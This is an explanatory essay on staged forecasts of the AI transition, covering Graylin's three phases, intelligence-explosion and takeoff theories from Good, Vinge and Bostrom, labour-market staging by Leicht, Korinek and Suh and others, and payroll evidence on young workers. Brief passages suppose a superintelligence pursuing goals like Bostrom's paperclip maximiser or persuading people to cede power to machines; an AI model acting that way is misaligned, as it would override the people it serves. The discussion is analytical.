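# Phased accounts of the AI transition and the threshold assumption behind them

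## What a phased account of the AI transition claims

A phased account of the AI transition divides the path to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into ordered stages, with a rule for when each one begins. Many of these accounts start with a disruption stage, in which AI unsettles work, information and social relations without surpassing people in general. Some add a later evaluation stage, in which developers test a very capable system before releasing it at scale. Writers use the stages to forecast and to argue about timing, since a problem that belongs to a later stage can look like one that can wait.

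A short example comes from *Our Next Reality* (2024), a book written as a debate between the technology entrepreneur Alvin Wang Graylin and his co-author Louis Rosenberg. In Voices of VR's podcast review, *“Our Next Reality” Book Debates Future of XR + AI*, Graylin is the optimist and Rosenberg is more sceptical, and the three phases come from Graylin's side.

*The 3 phases of AI evolution that could play out this century* (Graylin, 2024) counts its phases from the present. For the first ten years, AI is a tool that makes people more productive. From year 11 to year 50, it becomes a patron, supporting the growing number of people who no longer need a job while they pursue art, science or other interests. After fifty years, if not sooner, Graylin expects the world's many separate AGI systems to have merged into a single superintelligence wise enough to unite some 200 nations. (AGI, artificial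 general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks.) People should by then think of AI as their children. Counting from the book's publication, the second phase begins in the mid-2030s and the third in the mid-2070s.

Graylin is less clear about what ends each phase. He gives the first phase a length in years and describes people gradually leaving paid work, but he names no event that would mark its end. The second phase ends more definitely, when the AGI systems merge. He calls the dates estimates but stands by the order, provided that people manage to align these systems, which means getting them to pursue the aims their makers intended.

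### The four parts

Any phased account has an ordered list of stages, a rule for when one stage ends and the next begins, a claim about what changes at that point, and advice for each stage. Graylin's has all four, though he develops some more fully than others.

The order of the phases matters more than their dates. Graylin's account could still hold if his dates slipped by decades. But if superintelligence arrived while most people still had jobs, the patron phase would never happen, and anyone who had spent the 2030s preparing for forty years of it would have prepared for the wrong thing.

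At his last boundary Graylin makes several claims at once. AI surpasses human intelligence, the separate systems become one, and the result is benevolent. These can come apart. Many systems could each surpass people and remain rivals. As for benevolence, Graylin's argument is that understanding breeds patience: an adult who plays a board game with a small child does not try to crush the child, and a superintelligence would understand psychology, history and ethics better than any adult. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, held the opposite view of what follows from intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw nothing impossible in a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as it could, and he put the burden on its designers to give it friendly goals from the start. Graylin's advice depends on who is right here. He tells people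 to treat each other better because AI will learn its values by watching them, and that is poor protection against a machine with Bostrom's paperclip goal. (Graylin does also want more direct work on alignment, and he worries most about misuse by people.)

Two people could agree on everything AI can do today and still want opposite policies, because one expects an intermediate stage that the other doesn't. In *the messy middle*, Kinder describes a present state, Reality 1, and a Reality 3 in which AI and robots can do essentially everything people do. Kinder criticizes the habit in Silicon Valley of reasoning that if Reality 3 is nearly here, any response to job losses now is premature, and the only serious question is how to share the surplus later. Kinder thinks a Reality 2 lies between them, perhaps lasting decades, and that the most consequential decisions fall within it.

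### Terms that the boundaries depend on

Definitions of AGI differ, which matters when judging whether a system has reached it. "Superintelligence" is somewhat more clearly defined. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom applied the word to any intellect that far outdoes the ablest people in "practically every field", including wisdom, social skill and scientific creativity. He excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was capable in only one narrow domain and was not vastly better than the best players even there. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no individual could, but nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example, and both are too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect.

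In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) tightened the requirement from "practically every field" to every significant cognitive domain. Under the later wording, a machine that outperformed every scientist and strategist would still not qualify as superintelligent if it were ordinary in one such domain.

Graylin allows decades between his phases. Other writers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to take far less time, usually because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and that AI is then better at the research. In Bostrom's 2009 essay, the process starts with a "seed AI", a system advanced enough, and easy enough to modify, that it can build a smarter version of itself. That version does the same, each cycle runs faster than the last, and radical superintelligence arrives within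 weeks or hours. Bostrom presented this as one type of scenario and left room for a more gradual transition with several competing systems.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and institutions after its invention, and it tends to be slower than invention. A hospital can buy a diagnostic program quickly and then take years to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Graylin's second phase is mostly a claim about diffusion. Even once a machine can do a job, employers still have to adopt the machine, and somebody has to pay the people who used to do the work.

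### Three kinds of boundary

A stage can end because a system crosses a capability boundary, meaning that the system itself changes and becomes able to do something new. A child crosses one by learning to ride a bicycle without stabilisers. For AI, the capability might be a single skill or something general, such as matching people in every area.

A stage can also end because enough people use something, which makes its end a boundary of use. If the shops in a town stop taking cash one by one, at some point a resident can no longer get through the week without a bank card, although the card works exactly as it did a year earlier. Where the boundary falls depends on what one counts, and it comes sooner in the centre of town than at the edge. The start of Graylin's patron phase is a boundary of use because it depends on how many people can live without a wage.

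A decision can also create a sharp boundary between phases, even when the underlying process is gradual. The concrete in a new bridge gains strength gradually over several weeks, but cars start to cross on the morning when officials open the bridge. A company draws the same sort of line when it holds back a finished AI system until its testers are satisfied, and Bostrom's 2026 model includes a pause for evaluation.

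The three kinds of boundary depend on very different facts about AI. A boundary of use depends on a level of adoption, which economists can estimate even if they disagree about the cut-off. A decision boundary is sharp by construction, but it remains an open question whether the people deciding have a good reason to act at that point and the power to make the decision hold. Only a capability boundary can require an intelligence threshold, and only if the capability is general and the change is sudden. An intelligence threshold is a single level of general capability at which AI's properties or effects are supposed to change abruptly.

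### Where the idea came from

The early writers all chose capability as the boundary. Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) included in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Later writers quote the version by the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*,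 used Good's passage and gave the boundary its most famous name. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, defined the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in a computer, a network, a person closely joined to a machine or an improved human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is a little over four years away. He also outlined a disruption stage that would come first: automation would take higher and higher-level jobs, true technological unemployment would finally arrive, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. Vinge considered a decision boundary too, but rejected it because he thought the military and economic advantages of each advance were so compelling that a country which banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first.

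Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, replaced the single line with a series of them. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's fourth chapter, the marks on his curve are human level, then "crossover", then the point where one system is as capable as all of human civilization, then strong superintelligence. He also classified the transition from human level to superintelligence by speed: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). If both stay constant, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Past crossover, the system supplies most of the optimization power itself, so optimization power grows with its intelligence,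 and growth becomes exponential if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises as fast as optimization power, growth returns to a steady pace. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one.

All of these are capability boundaries, but they depend less on a sharp level of general intelligence than they seem to. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only the design of machines. A system that was superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else would set off the same explosion, provided AI research does not require those other abilities. Crossover is defined by a proportion, since it is the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with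 Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback already exists but is very weak. It would strengthen gradually as Google's products took over more of the staff's work, and crossover would be one point in that gradual increase.

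The guide describes the case for a rapid takeoff as unconvincing. The step that seemed most open to dispute was the claim that growth before crossover would either already be explosive or soon carry the system to crossover. Bostrom had also suggested that a human-level system might leap ahead by reading the whole internet or by running on much more hardware. An objection raised in the discussion below the guide was that developers would surely use those resources on the way to human level, leaving less for a leap afterwards. The objection has held up at least for reading, since companies now train language models on large parts of the internet from the outset.

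The stages of a phased account may not need a discrete intelligence threshold, and history gives some reason to doubt that there will be one. Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and the computing revolutions of the past fifty years, and argues that none of these past transitions was a strict singularity and that each disruption eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. In 2003, Bostrom warned against predicting superintelligence from the history of other breakthroughs, because none of those inventions could take over the work of inventing. His objection has force, but it shows only that AI could break the pattern. Whether it does will depend on how capability rises and what happens in the world as it rises. If capability rises smoothly, a change in how AI is used could still separate one stage from the next, and so could a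 decision to hold a system back for testing. Advice to wait for a certain level of intelligence would be harder to defend, since people might never see that level arrive.

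## Accounts in which jobs and institutions are disrupted first

Writers who expect AI to disrupt work first disagree about what would end that stage. Some say it ends when AI systems can do most kinds of jobs without human help. Others judge by how companies organize their work, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed watching the unemployment rate. A government would act at a different time depending on which marker it used.

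### Ordinary automation, then displacement

People who argue about AI and jobs tend to hold one of two views. In one, AI resembles farm machinery or the internet: some workers lose out, most find other work, and the country gets richer. In the other, AI eventually does almost everyone's job for less money. In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that both views are right, but about different periods. He is mainly concerned with how this sequence affects policy.

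In Leicht's first phase, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) outperform people at particular tasks in narrow fields. A software engineer might spend the day managing a group of agents instead of writing code, but the agents still can't do the work without the engineer. Leicht expects the usual economic forces to sustain employment. When software becomes cheaper to write, customers order more of it. Work that machines can't speed up, such as nursing, becomes relatively more expensive, so it pays better. New jobs also appear around the technology.

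In Leicht's account, the second phase begins when agents cross two thresholds. They become autonomous enough that people have nothing left to do in the fields where agents work well, so that a firm made up entirely of agents could deliver finished software. They also become general enough that displaced workers have too few other fields to move to. Both thresholds are necessary because if agents took over software completely and could do nothing else, programmers would suffer, but the labour market as a whole could absorb them.

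Economists usually reply to fears of this kind that even someone who is worse than a rival at everything can find work, because the rival has limited time and gains most by spending it on what it does best. Leicht thinks this would protect workers only weakly against AI agents, since anyone can copy an agent. The price of running one should keep falling as computing gets cheaper, while a wage can fall only so far before the worker can't live on it. People would also lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to stop working, a worry that overlaps with the idea of gradual disempowerment.

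Leicht suspects that about five years will separate the two phases, because agents are hard to train for work where success is difficult to define and he expects a political backlash to slow agent-run firms. His advice requires only that the phases be somewhat distinct.

If experts warn a government of mass job displacement and employment then holds steady for a few years, ministers will conclude that the experts were wrong and turn to others just as the warning is about to become useful. Leicht therefore wants people who fear the second phase to say openly that the first will look normal. He also wants them to support modest measures such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have had to take a worse-paid job. These measures would reduce hardship now and might leave politics calm enough for a serious debate about larger changes later.

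This makes the theory hard to check, because steady employment fits both Leicht's account and the view that AI is ordinary automation. He acknowledges this and asks for better data from government statisticians and AI companies on how customers use AI to automate work. The most useful measure would probably be how much work people still have to do in fields where agents already perform well. If that amount stopped shrinking while the agents kept improving, his autonomy threshold would start to look distant.

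AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026), by Deric Cheng and Jacob Schaal, describes a similar sequence in three periods. In the near term, job losses fall mainly on early-career staff and on occupations in which AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks. In the medium term, AI completes more work from start to finish, a few firms pull ahead, and governments that depend on payroll taxes run short of money. In the long term, machines surpass people at a growing share of valuable work, and jobs stop being a reliable source of income. The periods overlap and can start at different times in different industries, but the roadmap has no rule for telling when one has given way to the next.

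The roadmap's policies are much more specific. For the near term, it recommends wage insurance and short-time work schemes like Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, in which the state helps firms cut hours instead of staff. It credits *Kurzarbeit* with keeping German unemployment from rising in the 2008 financial crisis, and cites an estimate that an American wage-insurance programme raised the chance of employment by 8% to 17%. For the medium term, it proposes tax reform, perhaps through higher taxes on consumption or on the most profitable multinationals. In the long term, the public would own part of the AI industry, and the state would provide services such as health care and child care regardless of employment.

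Two details in the AI Frontiers roadmap complicate its sequence of stages. Cheng and Schaal cite research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. If so, the near term could include a sudden wave of layoffs even if AI advanced only gradually, because firms had put off replacing people until business was bad. They also report that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson think governments should start experimenting now with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive assets, because spreading ownership widely would take decades. Work on this policy may therefore have to begin in the first stage, even though the roadmap assigns it to the last.

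Unlike the roadmap, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* specifies a trigger. The company's economic proposals for the United States come in three tiers, which Fortune (2026) reported would take effect at national unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. The rate was 4.3% in June 2026. At 5%, Anthropic would add training grants and wage insurance and let people hold stakes in AI companies through existing capital accounts. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, the second tier expands unemployment insurance, and the third introduces new tax bases and payments resembling a universal basic income.

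This kind of trigger doesn't require anyone to agree on what AGI is or whether it has arrived. Its weakness is that unemployment can reach 5% in an ordinary recession and can stay low while AI pushes down pay. Anthropic accepts the second point and says governments should also watch wages, underemployment, the size of the labour force and the share of national income that goes to workers.

### Slow organizations and fast software

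The boundary can also lie inside companies. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* that AI's effects are delayed mainly because organizations use it to speed up individual tasks without changing the surrounding work. A team can draft a contract in minutes but still wait two weeks for the usual approvals.

Their first stage, augmentation, covers most present use. A teacher asks AI to draft a lesson plan and then edits it. In the second stage, automation, the teacher hands over whole tasks. AI writes the plan, sets the test and helps to mark it, but the school runs as it always has. In the third, reconstruction, the school reorganizes teaching around a continuous record of what each pupil understands. Rothschild and his co-authors think this stage brings the largest disruption. They see early signs of it in software development, where people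 increasingly decide what to build and edit the result while agents do the work in between.

They compare AI to electric power. At first, factories replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and productivity rose only modestly. It surged once owners rearranged the machines, which no longer had to stand where a central engine could drive them.

The same delay can show up in national statistics as a productivity J-curve. A company that pays staff for a year to clean up its data and rewrite its procedures records their wages as a cost, but the improved procedures don't yet count as output. Measured productivity dips while companies make these investments and rises later, when the investments raise output. Rothschild and colleagues are unsure whether AI will cause a dip or only a period of muted growth. They expect the middle stage to be especially unsettling for workers, whose jobs start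 to change while firms put money into equipment ahead of training.

They name four obstacles to the final stage, all of which could persist however capable the models became. First, firms don't trust agents with real authority, partly because it is unclear who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Second, company data is often in a form that agents can't use reliably. Third, business systems are designed for a person reading a screen. Fourth, large firms can afford to rebuild themselves but have little wish to disrupt a profitable business, while new firms have the motive but lack the money.

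Rothschild and his co-authors still think that reconstruction will come, because a competitor will eventually show that it works. They base this prediction on the comparison with electricity and a general argument about competition, and their examples of finished reconstruction in shopping, news and education are hypothetical. They advise firms to invest early in data that agents can read, redesign work around AI and settle in advance which decisions an agent may make. All of them work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI tools to such firms.

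The stages also overlap. One company might be rebuilding its software team while its lawyers use AI only to summarize documents, so the economy could be in all three stages at once.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, makes a related distinction to clear up a confusion among forecasters. (Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the text.) The report separates the moment when an AI system with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the moment when widely used products include that capability. The effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure only later. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect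 on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

The difference also appears in expert surveys. In the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap may reflect the time it takes to put a capability to use. But rewording a question can shift such answers by a decade or more, so the survey is poor evidence for the length of the delay.

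In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and his RAND colleagues warn against assuming a similar delay for AI, since companies can distribute software almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A very capable system might also help arrange its own deployment. But the ChatGPT figure shows only that the middle stage can arrive quickly. Opening an account is closer to installing an electric motor than to rebuilding the factory, so Rothschild and his co-authors would expect the delay to come afterwards.

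The RAND paper attaches different policies to different stages. Safety and security measures should respond as soon as a dangerous capability exists, because a system can do harm before many people use it. Labour and education policy can wait for observed changes in the economy, which usually leave more time. That is reasonable if the gaps between stages stay long, but if they shrink to a year or two, a ministry that waits for labour statistics will have very little time left to retrain anyone.

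### Why wages might rise and then collapse

Leicht's two phases describe a turn in the labour market without deriving it. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek offers a derivation from economic theory, dividing history into ages by which input to production is scarce. In the Malthusian age, land was scarce and people multiplied until they earned just enough to survive. In the industrial age, labour became the scarce input because investors could multiply machines much faster than families could raise workers, and average returns to labour grew about twentyfold. With AGI and robots that can do physical work, machines could replace people entirely, and labour would then be no scarcer than machines.

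That version takes AGI for granted. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model machines gradually taking over work, which lets them show when and why wages change direction.

The model breaks all human work into small tasks that never change. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. The model ranks tasks by complexity, which its authors prefer to interpret as the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. By this measure, adding a column of numbers is very simple, while walking over rough ground is complex, even though people find it easy.

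In Korinek and Suh's model, people can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity. That level rises exponentially, as computing power has done. The share of tasks below it is Φ, the amount of capital (machines of all kinds) is K, and the amount of labour is L. On an automated task, one unit of capital does exactly what one unit of labour would do.

The tasks complement each other, meaning that plenty of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. An airline with twice as many planes and the same number of pilots can't fly twice as many passengers. A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily tasks replace each other, and the model generally sets it below 1. In the main simulations σ is 0.5, which simplifies the formula for output to:

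Y = A ÷ (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

Here A is the general level of technology. The formula holds while labour is scarce, meaning K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Employers then use people only for tasks that machines can't do, and pay them more than they pay for an equivalent machine. Once the inequality fails, some people work on automated tasks beside the machines, and employers pay the same for a worker as for a machine.

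A small example shows the effect. Take an economy with 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 400 machines, and let automation advance while the number of machines stays the same. With σ at 0.5, the model gives these results, where output and wages are multiples of their level with no automation. (In the last row, the human-only tasks need just 50 workers, and the other 50 work beside the machines on automated tasks.)

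| Tasks machines can do | Machines on each automated task | Workers on each human-only task | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 70 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 90 | 4.4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

At first, automation puts idle machines to work and frees people for the tasks that limit output, so wages rise. Later, too many workers compete for the few tasks that only humans can do, and wages fall. Wages peak when machines can do about 55 of the 100 tasks, and the entire gain is gone by the time machines can do 80. Output keeps rising while wages fall, so a government that tracked only growth would miss the problem.

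In this example, wages start to fall without AGI, while almost half of all tasks still require people, because automation has spread faster than the stock of machines has grown. If the number of machines had doubled to 800 by the time they could do 70 tasks, the wage would be about 3.9, well above its level when they could do 50. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

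If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, then with the paper's parameter values, wages keep growing as long as the share of work that only people can do shrinks by less than 18% a year. Wages grow fastest when that share shrinks by 9% a year. Above 18%, capital can't accumulate fast enough to keep up with automation, and wages eventually fall to the return on a machine and stay there, even though some tasks always remain for people.

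Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. The economy starts with about 61% of tasks automated and workers receiving 66% of income. Under business as usual, the share of tasks left to people falls by 1% a year, and output and wages both grow by roughly 2%. Two AGI scenarios assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity, which machines reach after 20 years in one and 5 in the other. In the slower scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. In the faster one, they collapse after about 3 years. In the paper's calibration, the collapse leaves wages nearly two-thirds below their starting level. The fourth scenario combines a burst of automation with a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but they start to grow again around year 9, once enough capital has accumulated.

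The AGI scenarios take their dates from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, so the dates aren't evidence that wages will fall on any particular schedule. The model does show how the result depends on the assumptions. If complexity has a maximum, wages are certain to collapse once machines reach it, however much people save. Fast automation can make wages collapse earlier, or make them collapse even if there is no maximum.

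Full automation does create a discontinuity in the model's highest possible wage. As long as even a few tasks need people, enough capital can make their labor extremely valuable. If machines could do 99% of tasks and capital were unlimited, the highest possible wage with σ at 0.5 would be 10,000 times the return on a machine after a collapse. Once machines can do the last task, the highest possible wage immediately drops to that return. In both of the simulated AGI scenarios, however, wages have already collapsed by then.

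Other assumptions can shift or reverse the downturn in wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. When they let automation speed up research, technology improves so quickly that wages can recover and keep rising. A government could also hold back automation. In their example, it starts to do so after year 14 of the slower AGI scenario and wages keep growing, but the country eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

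The assumption that tasks never change is disputable, because new technology has often created new work. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old tasks, and that writing instructions for an AI system, for example, still consists of deciding what one wants, reading the output and trying again. This is plausible for basic mental operations, but nobody has a complete list of them to check it against.

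In their basic model, machines also start work as soon as they are capable, with none of the obstacles that Rothschild and his co-authors describe. A slow rollout would give capital time to accumulate, which helps wages in the model. Because pay adjusts until everyone who wants a job has one, the model has no unemployment at any stage. If the economy behaved like this, wages could collapse without triggering any of Anthropic's three tiers, which is a good reason to take its list of additional signals seriously.

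### Doubts about a fixed order

All of these accounts put some economic disruption before the most advanced AI. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three paths in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), where that order is one possibility among several.

In the first path, a silent intelligence explosion, AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough starts a rapid feedback loop in AI research, and superintelligence arrives in a society much like today's. In the second, a turbocharged economy, AI agents take on larger and larger tasks, many people lose their jobs, a few become enormously rich, and governments learn by trial and error to handle autonomous systems. The intelligence explosion comes later. In the third, AI changes how people think and decide before it changes much else, as it becomes part of how they find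 information, judge evidence and reach agreements.

The best preparation differs greatly between these paths. Someone who expected a silent explosion would focus on automating safety research and perhaps arranging a coordinated slowdown, and would leave most other problems until superintelligence could help with them. In a turbocharged economy, writing laws for human-level agents and keeping power from concentrating would be more useful. If AI changed people's thinking first, the early priority would be to find out which AI advisers deserve trust, because those advisers would affect every later decision.

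Forethought believes that the silent path gets too much attention, partly because it is easy to picture. It reasons that present systems already seem close to being able to change much of society, and that technology rarely advances in large jumps. Bostrom warns against relying on precedents, because no earlier invention could take over the work of inventing. His warning counts against the point about large jumps but not the point about present systems. Forethought gives no probabilities for the three paths and is more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be.

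It also says people could change the order. For instance, funders might speed up the development of tools that help people coordinate, so that these exist before superintelligence. This would be difficult to fit into Leicht's scheme, where the order depends on what is hard for AI to learn and the main task is to prepare for that order.

A single sequence may not fit the whole economy. Each field can go through a period when people outperform AI, then a "cyborg period" when a person and an AI working together outperform either alone, and finally a period when the person's help adds nothing. Chess and go have gone through all three. Programming looks closer to the cyborg period, and running a company is still mostly up to people. Some fields might skip the cyborg period or never leave it.

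This makes the boundary unusually easy to test, at least in games, where researchers can remove the human from the team and see whether it plays worse. The same test would be slow and expensive for a company's strategy, because the effects of a bad decision may take years to appear.

The order of these separate transitions could matter more than their average date. If AI greatly improved negotiation before it took over AI research, governments and companies might agree on limits for the most powerful systems. If it first became very good at producing and spreading ideas, a new ideology might lead a country to nationalize its AI laboratories, or persuade people that handing power to machines was virtuous. Neither scenario has a single moment when AI as a whole goes from weak to strong.

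*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026) argues that the case for starting to act now doesn't depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually, create new ones or do all three at once. That seems right for measures such as better labour statistics, which would be useful in every case. The argument is less convincing for a choice like the one Forethought describes, between putting almost everything into safety research and spreading the effort more widely.

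### Which accounts need AGI

Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* separates two disagreements behind the forecasts, one about how capable AI will become and another about how quickly it will spread through the economy. The same distinction helps sort the accounts, since some of their later stages depend on a new level of general ability, while others could begin with systems companies already have.

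| Account | What brings on the later stage | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek | AGI, with capable robots soon after | Yes |
| Leicht | Agents need no human help in most fields | Something close to it |
| AI Frontiers | Machines surpass people at a growing share of work | Only towards the end, if at all |
| Sarma and colleagues | A capability exists, then spreads, then has measurable effects | For the first step, when AGI is the capability in question |
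| Korinek and Suh | Automation outruns capital, or machines can do every task | No, though AGI guarantees the collapse in the basic model |
| Forethought | Depends on the path | Not for the early economic or social changes |
| Separate transitions by field | AI alone does as well as a person working with AI | No |
| Rothschild and colleagues | Firms and markets reorganize around agents | No |
| Anthropic | Unemployment reaches a set level | No |

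Leicht's account is the hardest to classify. The agents he describes don't have to match people at everything, and a few fields could stay human without saving the labour market. But the agents must work unaided in so many fields that displaced workers run out of alternatives, and by some definitions that would already be AGI. They could still cross this threshold gradually. Agents might master accounting one year and logistics three years later, making it a little harder each time for workers to change fields. Economists might only be able to date the start of the second phase afterwards.

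## What AI has done to employment so far

American employment has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have found no general loss of jobs to AI. They have found that people in their early twenties now hold fewer of the jobs that AI seems best suited to, but they disagree about whether AI is the reason.

### How economists compare exposed and unexposed workers

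Few companies publish which tasks they have handed to AI, so most studies rely on exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers rate how much AI could help with each task in an occupation and combine the ratings into a score. Software developers and bookkeeping clerks score high, while electricians and janitors score low. Researchers then compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations before and after ChatGPT's release.

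*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) compares workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with workers in the least exposed quarter. It measures exposure with an index that scores the abilities a job requires rather than its tasks. The economists who built the index made no claim about what exposure does to workers, so a high score is compatible with AI replacing them or making them more valuable.

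The comparison measures how far employment in exposed jobs ends up below the level it would have reached by growing as fast as employment in less exposed jobs. This relative gap is easy to mistake for a fall in employment. Suppose a country has 200 young workers, half of them in exposed jobs. The table shows three ways its labour market could change.

| | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | All jobs | Gap |
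|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 200 | none |
| After a boom | 100 | 125 | 225 | 20% |
| After ten people change fields | 90 | 110 | 200 | 18% |
| After a slump | 72 | 90 | 162 | 20% |

The gap between the exposed group and the comparison group is almost the same whether the country gains 25 jobs, loses 38 or keeps the number it had. The ten people who change fields count twice, because they shrink the exposed group and enlarge the comparison group. Finding out whether anyone is out of work also requires looking at the totals.

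### Young workers in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a gap in records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. The three Stanford economists followed a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Payroll records list people who actually work at a firm, whereas job advertisements can stay online when the firm has no real plan to hire. The sample is large enough to study young software developers separately from older ones. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using task ratings that an earlier team had made with GPT-4.

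Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%. There was no comparable gap among more experienced workers.

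These figures look much like the example in which people change fields. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether workers were switching between exposure groups more often and found no meaningful change. But their check would miss a graduate who would once have started in marketing and now starts in a warehouse, because that person never held the exposed job. Part of the 19% may therefore be young people who are working, though perhaps not in the career they trained for.

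The headline figures were not all calculated the same way, so comparing them can give a false impression of the trend. The economists reported a relative decline of 13% in August 2025 and 16% in November 2025, both from a statistical model that removes changes affecting a whole firm. The 19% figure is a simpler comparison without that adjustment. On this simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the update, the economists acknowledge that the firm-adjusted estimates still show a relative decline but have become more sensitive to how they set up the model.

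The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. A general hiring slowdown could also produce this pattern, because exposed jobs more often require a degree and so more people enter them at 22 or later. If every firm stopped hiring, exposed jobs would soon have few 23-year-olds, while a warehouse would still have those who joined at 18. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

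Their most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from a second measure, Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. These records distinguish automated use, where the user hands over a task, from collaborative use, where the user works through it with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% more for each standard deviation of additional automated use. The relationship weakened steadily with age. Collaborative use had no such association with decline, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment. A rise in interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. The measure is limited because it covers one company's product and relies on Claude itself to sort the conversations.

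Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at reproducing what people learn from textbooks than what they learn on the job. For example, a language model can reproduce the reporting rules a new accountant knows, but an experienced accountant also knows which clients tend to leave things out. Employment of experienced workers did grow faster in occupations that depend on practical knowledge. The corresponding result for young people in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge is harder to interpret because it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education.

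The main result also weakens after adjusting for education. Without adjustments, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. Once the economists account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to 9 points and is only weakly significant. This adjustment removes part of AI's effect if AI substitutes for formal education, but the smaller estimate is better if the market for graduates has weakened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It is hard to tell which estimate is right because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates.

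The pandemic had also moved the two groups apart before ChatGPT existed. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, and by November 2022 the groups were roughly back where they had been in 2018 and 2019. A simple return to normal would not explain the remaining loss of about 17 points.

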